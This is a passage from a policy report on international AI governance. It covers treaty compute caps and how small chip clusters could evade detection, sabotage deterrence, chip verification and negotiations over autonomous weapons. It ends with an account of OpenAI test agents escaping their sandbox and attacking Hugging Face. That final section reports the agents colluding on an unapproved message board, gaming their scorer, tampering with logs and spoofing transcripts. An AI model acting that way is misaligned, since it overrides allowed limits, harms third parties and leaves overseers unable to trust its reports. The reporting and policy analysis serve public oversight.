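The cut-off of 16 chips follows from a calculation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the draft's standard precision, and twice as many at a lower precision that also works for training. Scher and colleagues assume the lower precision but also that the chips reach only half their top speed, so the two adjustments cancel out. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the time to reach the training cap is

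10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

The same cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the threshold at which monitoring begins. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross that threshold by accident, and a cheat with a cluster just small enough to stay undeclared would need a long time to reach the upper threshold.

Better training methods would shorten the wait. The draft's commentary cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, training that needs 10²⁴ operations today would take the 16 chips 244 days after one year of progress, 81 days after two, 27 after three and 9 after four. After about 4.2 years it would need fewer than 10²² operations, so a developer could do it in a week without telling anyone.

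A treaty violator could finish a two-year training run sooner by waiting eight and a half months for better methods before starting, which would take less than 20 months in total. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7, and a similar improvement would shorten a two-year run to about 100 days.

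The table applies the same arithmetic to other cluster sizes. The last column gives the institute's estimate of how soon authorities could register clusters of each size after the treaty took effect.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the cap | Time after two years of threefold progress | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 19 minutes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 hours | Day 1 |
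| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.3 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 13 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 81 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 3.6 years | Never |

With the methods of 2025, the authorities would find most clusters just before they could reach the cap. If governments signed two years later, a cluster of 100 chips could reach the cap in 13 days, almost three months before the authorities expected to find it. About half of that time has already passed.

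The cap is a cautious guess, however, and a dangerous model may need far more computation. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take 16 chips 200 years. If progress cut the computation required threefold each year, it would take 4.2 years to fall to the cap. The treaty also limits research to slow this progress, and halving its pace would extend the 4.2 years to 8.4. The chip limits would therefore delay such a model by several years, with the exact length depending on the research limits, which are the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

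### Certified countries and a shared project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes supervising frontier development rather than stopping it, through national regulators, an international agency that certifies them, and chip exports only to certified countries. Training runs would face extra scrutiny from 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the institute's treaty would ban them.

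The system would grow out of existing rules. Developers that have to tell officials about a large training run could later have to show that the run is safe, as a nuclear operator must before building a reactor. A register of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Countries would have a strong reason to join because chips improve so fast that a developer cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Like the IAEA, the agency would also spread the benefits of the technology. The institute's treaty would do this only for AI that already exists or has a narrow use.

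In the last part of the plan, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share machines that none could easily afford alone. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter, because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks. Allies paid different shares of the F-35's development and received different rights in return. The programme also became notorious for delays and high costs.

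Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He considers a national project the most secure. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

The plan's main weakness is that China would probably stay outside it. Belfield considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and expects an agency of US allies. But China has leading laboratories and a growing chip industry, so withholding chips might slow it without bringing it under inspection. Chinese leaders could also see the allied project as an attempt to dominate them. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his plan offers a way to regain access. That offer has since lost some value. According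 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Washington now licenses sales to China of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments do not need a treaty to restrain one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to the paper, a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it may gain an overwhelming military advantage, such as a way to locate every nuclear submarine. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and the threat of sabotage gives each government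 a reason not to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, for deterrence based on the threat of sabotaging rivals' AI projects. Sabotage could start with covert cyber attacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing a data centre. They believe that large AI projects are so easy to disrupt that this deterrence already exists. To keep it stable, governments would build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them and say in advance how they would escalate. They would also track chips to keep them away from terrorists.

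Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation. Retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, and nobody can say which training run will be the dangerous one. A government may wait too long, or act too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining the thresholds for escalation is a problem with no purely technical solution. Sabotage may also do little lasting damage, because a developer can keep copies of its work and start again elsewhere.

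The institute's treaty also allows sabotage and air strikes, but its published limits would give governments a common definition of a violation, and its inspections would let them settle doubts before resorting to force. Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement, and a government that fears attacks on its data centres might become more willing to negotiate.

### What inspectors could check

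All these proposals depend on knowing what rivals are doing. Large data centres are the easiest to find. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

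Sales records would reveal many smaller clusters, but not those built from smuggled chips. The institute's researchers estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips, which nobody would have to declare.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the owner is training a new model or running an existing one. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could permit only slow connections between them. They could also measure power use or repeat part of a declared job to see whether the results match. For now, these checks require inspectors on site, because owners could probably tamper with remote monitoring. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

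Engineers hope to build some of these checks into the chips. A chip could help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 100 kilometres away. Belfield also describes chips that stop working unless their permit is regularly renewed, and chips that start a large training run only when several parties approve it.

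These features are not ready. A 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security estimated that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. By late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They think adding the features to existing chips might take another one or two years. Until then, a treaty would need foreign inspectors inside commercial data centres, where they might learn trade secrets. The Soviet Union refused similarly intrusive inspections in 1946.

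Research is even harder to monitor, because a small team could develop a new method on ordinary computers. The draft relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect it. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

It is also unclear how inspectors would notice an existing model doing forbidden research. In August 2025, the institute's researchers thought models were too weak for this to matter much. By June 2026, OpenAI was treating automated AI research as a severe risk. A treaty signed now would probably have to control how people use the strongest existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

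### Would someone build it anyway?

The existence argument is strong against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is within the range of how far open-weight models lag on hacking. If China stopped too but other countries did not, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A treaty would stop these rivals as well, but only if its members controlled something that every rival needed.

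A few companies currently dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield points out that nuclear technology is less concentrated. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. As long as frontier training needs thousands of these chips, a few governments could prevent superintelligence if they agreed to.

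If a few dozen chips became enough, those governments would lose that power, and the existence argument would be right. Steady gains in efficiency could bring this about, as could training across many small sites or an approach to AI that needs little computation. Today's models learn from far more data than a person does, which suggests that large savings are still possible. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for his institutions too. The chip controls add to the problem because they reward anyone who learns to manage with fewer chips.

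A treaty is already too late for some capabilities. It could limit further training of Kimi K3 and other published models, but it could not stop people from using them to attack computer networks. The strongest argument for a treaty is therefore the danger from systems that nobody has built yet. People who think superintelligence is impossible or far away will see mainly the drawbacks, such as slower progress in medicine and heavy losses for investors, while those who take a 10% risk of extinction seriously will consider these drawbacks small.

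### Where diplomacy stands

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. AI executives have proposed less restrictive measures. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to accepting the evaluators and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. This commitment allows outsiders to monitor the companies but does not require anyone to slow down.

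Wang, the co-author of the sabotage strategy, published an essay on November 22 about the danger of losing control of superintelligence. VOA quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine" that people could control a system a thousand times smarter than they are. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A formal treaty would also need the votes of 67 senators, including at least a few Republicans.

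The United States and China have at least begun to talk. On September 21, China Daily reported that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

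The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences over AI. He said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi for the third time that year.

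It is unclear whether officials held the session promised by November. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, the two governments can later disagree about what "involved" means, or about whether they promised anything.

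The institute's researchers expect a treaty to come in stages, and the warning channel resembles one of their early steps. Later steps would include confidential yearly reports on powerful systems, notice of large training runs and trials of inspection methods. Nothing officials have described so far would limit training, register chips or admit inspectors. Every H200 chip Nvidia sells to China adds to the stock that inspectors would one day have to find, although legal sales at least leave a record.

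## Autonomous weapons and rules on human responsibility

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That same week, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over what such a promise should require. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Most of the proposals there would ban some kinds of autonomous weapons, limit how commanders use the rest, and ensure that a person is responsible for each attack.

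An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that attack. Some are decades old, such as ships' guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Demand has grown in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself can keep working without that link. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if a person approves each attack and "on the loop" if a person only watches and can intervene. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 brought a stricter idea into the debate, meaningful human control, which also requires the person to understand the weapon and answer for its use.

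### Who answers for one strike

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could predict or control. People normally deserve blame only if they knew, or should have known, what would happen and could have prevented it. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, argued in 2007 that often nobody would meet these conditions when an autonomous weapon caused harm, so using such weapons would be wrong.

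Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley over two hours. One drone's software, trained mostly on pictures taken in summer, mistakes a snow-covered tractor for an armoured carrier. The drone kills three farm workers.

- The operator launched the drone on a lawful order. She had no video of the last seconds, so she neither knew about the tractor nor had a chance to stop the attack.
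- The commander chose the valley and the time. Intelligence reports had found no civilians there, and the army's tests had rated the drone as reliable. The law can punish commanders for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime.
- The programmer trained the software two years earlier as part of a large team. He did not know that the army would use it in snow, and had no say in the decision.
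- The supplier built what the army ordered. American law generally protects a military contractor from claims over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

Prosecutors would struggle to convict any of them of a war crime, which generally requires intent or recklessness. But if the supplier had run winter tests, found the error and told the army, a commander who read the warning and sent the drones anyway would have acted recklessly. The gap in responsibility therefore depends partly on people's duties to find out about such errors and pass on what they learn, which rules can change.

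### The draft of December 2025

CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. From 2024 it worked on the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether that agreement would be binding.

The December 18 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person described its targets in advance, as the commander did in the valley.

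The draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits attacking civilians and using an autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. Much of this repeats existing law, but the rule on anticipating effects is important for machine learning because commanders would have to ask how the software performs in particular conditions, such as snow.

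The next part calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should:

- keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during the operation;
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself;
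- confine it to a set perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. People could make all their decisions before launch, so the mission in the valley might well satisfy the draft. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects that the draft calls for human control but does not explicitly ban weapons that inherently lack it.

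The draft rules out transferring responsibility to a machine. States must ensure that individuals are accountable, investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war, and take action afterwards. They should also give operators clear instructions, training and controls they can understand. But the draft does not settle who is responsible when several people each contributed a little to a disaster, and it sets no separate duties for suppliers. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots argued that real accountability requires meaningful human control. Without it, a state could obey the rule by blaming an operator who could not have prevented the deaths.

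The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supported a later draft from July 2026 as a basis for a treaty but wanted two more limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, mainly because software may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A drone searching for a bus that carried troops in the morning would not detect that it was carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon.

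### What the final text left out

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of September 4. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's definition and its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on cuts. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics or human rights law, and it drops the July draft's requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

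Traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked, would have done the most to close the responsibility gap. Without a record from the drone, they may never learn whether the error in the valley came from the software, a bad setting or the commander's orders. Brazil's delegate said the group also weakened the prohibitions and no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

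The wording on human control is looser too. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The adopted phrase is "control and human judgment", and Italy's delegate described people as exercising these "directly or indirectly". An officer who set the drone's search area hours earlier could claim indirect control.

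The new definition covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself, even if its makers designed it for something else. But in a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition, the chairman distinguishes a category of targets from a specific group that officers have identified. A drone searching a valley for any armoured vehicle is therefore autonomous under this definition, while one sent against a particular column apparently is not, even though it too could hit a tractor that had pulled onto the road.

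### Votes in New York and positions in Geneva

In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, large majorities have supported rules on autonomous weapons, though only in non-binding resolutions. The assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

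Positions in Geneva were further apart. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records delegates in September 2026 discussing what should follow the report. Russia saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions or restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepted human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States praised the report and asked for more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges of national practice. India also wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

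China said only that it supported developing rules within the convention. In 2018 it had backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict China little.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. By early September, 70 of the convention's 128 members supported opening negotiations, and by November around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. But the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

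### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument "by consensus". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

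Accounts differ on who blocked the stronger mandate. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans had sought a compromise. It also reports that China was open to a new protocol, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement. Russia was therefore the main obstacle that week, but even without its objections, the leading arms makers would not have been ready to join a treaty.

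Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as other governments did for the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In September, Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, as Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Supporters reply that such a treaty can make a weapon harder to justify, buy and finance, even for countries outside it.

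In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban is a counterexample to the claim that a military capability will exist whatever governments decide. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they are already buying drones that resist jamming.

### The Pentagon's directive and voluntary declarations

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on military AI, ordered another revision by September 3, 2026. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Unlike Anthropic's,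 OpenAI's contractual limit on autonomous weapons depends on existing law and Pentagon policy, so the directive gives it little force.

The directive is more specific about testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. At the development stage, one of the three is the under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

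Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review, but not the legal check, when there is an urgent military need. The testing rules are stricter than anything the UN group adopted, and they might have exposed the snow problem in the valley. But the Pentagon wrote these rules for itself and can change them without asking Congress or other governments, and victims cannot enforce them in court.

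Voluntary international declarations have the same weakness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* reports that the United States, after opposing a treaty in 2021, joined a 70-country statement that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". In 2023 it launched its own declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. The separate REAIM summits have produced similar principles. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that experts advising REAIM wanted to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, and contrasts their hopes with Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on adopting military AI faster.

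### Does a person in the loop have control?

A rule requiring human approval achieves little if the person has no time to think. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once and prepare some targets weeks ahead, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each decision.

In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that helps find targets, to let about 20 people do as much targeting work as a staff of 2,000 did in the Iraq war. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people dividing the decisions equally would have 72 seconds for each, and a single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

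The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant. His anonymous sources said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts must examine each target independently. If the sources are right, officers formally approved the targets but relied on the machine for nearly everything else. Because a person made the final decision, the UN definition of an autonomous weapon would not cover Lavender.

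People also tend to defer to machines when they do have time. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it missed. Many students also followed the aid's advice when their instruments showed it was wrong.

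In Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Investigators blamed the system's classification rules, the battery crew's training and a fault in the aircraft's identification equipment.

Some people defer to AI more than others. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew more were better balanced. Training can therefore help, though the participants were civilians and nobody's life depended on their answers.

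People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, and a well-tested weapon might sometimes kill fewer civilians than a frightened crew.

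An army could test whether its operators have real control by putting wrong targets into exercises and counting how many they reject. If the operators approve nearly all of these targets, their approval adds little safety. It may also expose them to unfair blame, because investigators will find an operator's name beside every strike, even though others designed the system and the operator could barely influence it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

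### Does existing law already assign responsibility?

Russia and Türkiye argue that these weapons don't need new law, and the United States wants to clarify existing rules first. Their case is serious because the law of war already requires commanders to take precautions, check their targets and cancel an attack if they learn it would be unlawful. A treaty with more than 170 member states requires governments to review new weapons before using them. A state is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. In the valley, the state would owe compensation if the strike broke the law, even if investigators cleared all four people.

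Ordinary weapons can also kill civilians without any individual facing punishment. In August 2021 an American drone crew watched a man in Kabul for about eight hours, mistook him for a terrorist and fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made every decision, yet the Pentagon disciplined nobody after an inquiry found mistakes but no violation of the law. Defenders of existing law can fairly argue that banning autonomous weapons would not have helped the victims' family.

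But Kabul also shows that assigning responsibility may mean little in practice. Victims generally cannot sue a foreign state over its military operations, and international courts need that state's consent to hear a case. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the International Criminal Court. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not change this unless it created its own investigators or a right to compensation, and the draft contained neither.

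New rules could do more before an attack than after it. Existing law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what a supplier must disclose. Türkiye's delegate said that even the word "must" in the September report creates no new duties for states. A binding text could require tests in winter, a record of what the drone detected, and a commander who has read the test results and the drone's limits. A military court could then punish him for ignoring those limits, without proving that he meant to kill the farm workers.

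## The Hugging Face attack and what developers answer for

Companies, like armies, may have to answer for a machine doing something nobody ordered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The attack has since led to two lawsuits and several official inquiries over what OpenAI owes and to whom.

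### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents got onto the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), which relays NBC News, adds that the agents got into five customer datasets.

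OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days to study how the agents behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to the report's figures as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

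The agents were apparently trying to raise their test score. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Greenblatt reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats and also tried to tamper with logs. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's record of its own work is poor evidence of what it did.

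Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on July 16, when it still didn't know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On July 20 the two companies compared their findings and realized they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and on July 21 OpenAI announced its part in the attack. OpenAI had taken 12 days from the agents' escape to connect them with Hugging Face.

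### Missed warnings and other victims

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, one day before the agents got out again. The company says the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The warnings matter legally because courts more readily blame a company for harm it could have foreseen.

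Other organisations were affected too. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In August OpenAI learned that its agents had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it reported this on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later.

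OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents are not known to have involved attacks on outsiders. OpenAI had made only 27 of the more than 80 cases public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

### Who asked for answers

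In August, City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that a coalition of 15 states was demanding more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had only used it internally, and the difference matters because many AI rules begin to apply when a developer releases a model.

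In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman with questions about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. That month, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on them. It normally obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later breaks it.

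A public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control agents it knew were misbehaving. According to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, the group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

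California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the most powerful case on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, which would break the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger to a whole community. He wants a court to order safer practices, take away profits from the unsafe ones and impose fines. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta complained OpenAI had answered an earlier subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

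OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the agents' behaviour. By mid-November no court had ruled on either suit.

A criminal case looks unlikely. American law punishes people who intentionally break into a computer, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that if a foreign state had done the same thing, Americans would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

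### What the laws require

The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance are much older than AI. California also has a law written for frontier developers, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. New York and Illinois then passed laws built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act is broader and carries much larger fines.

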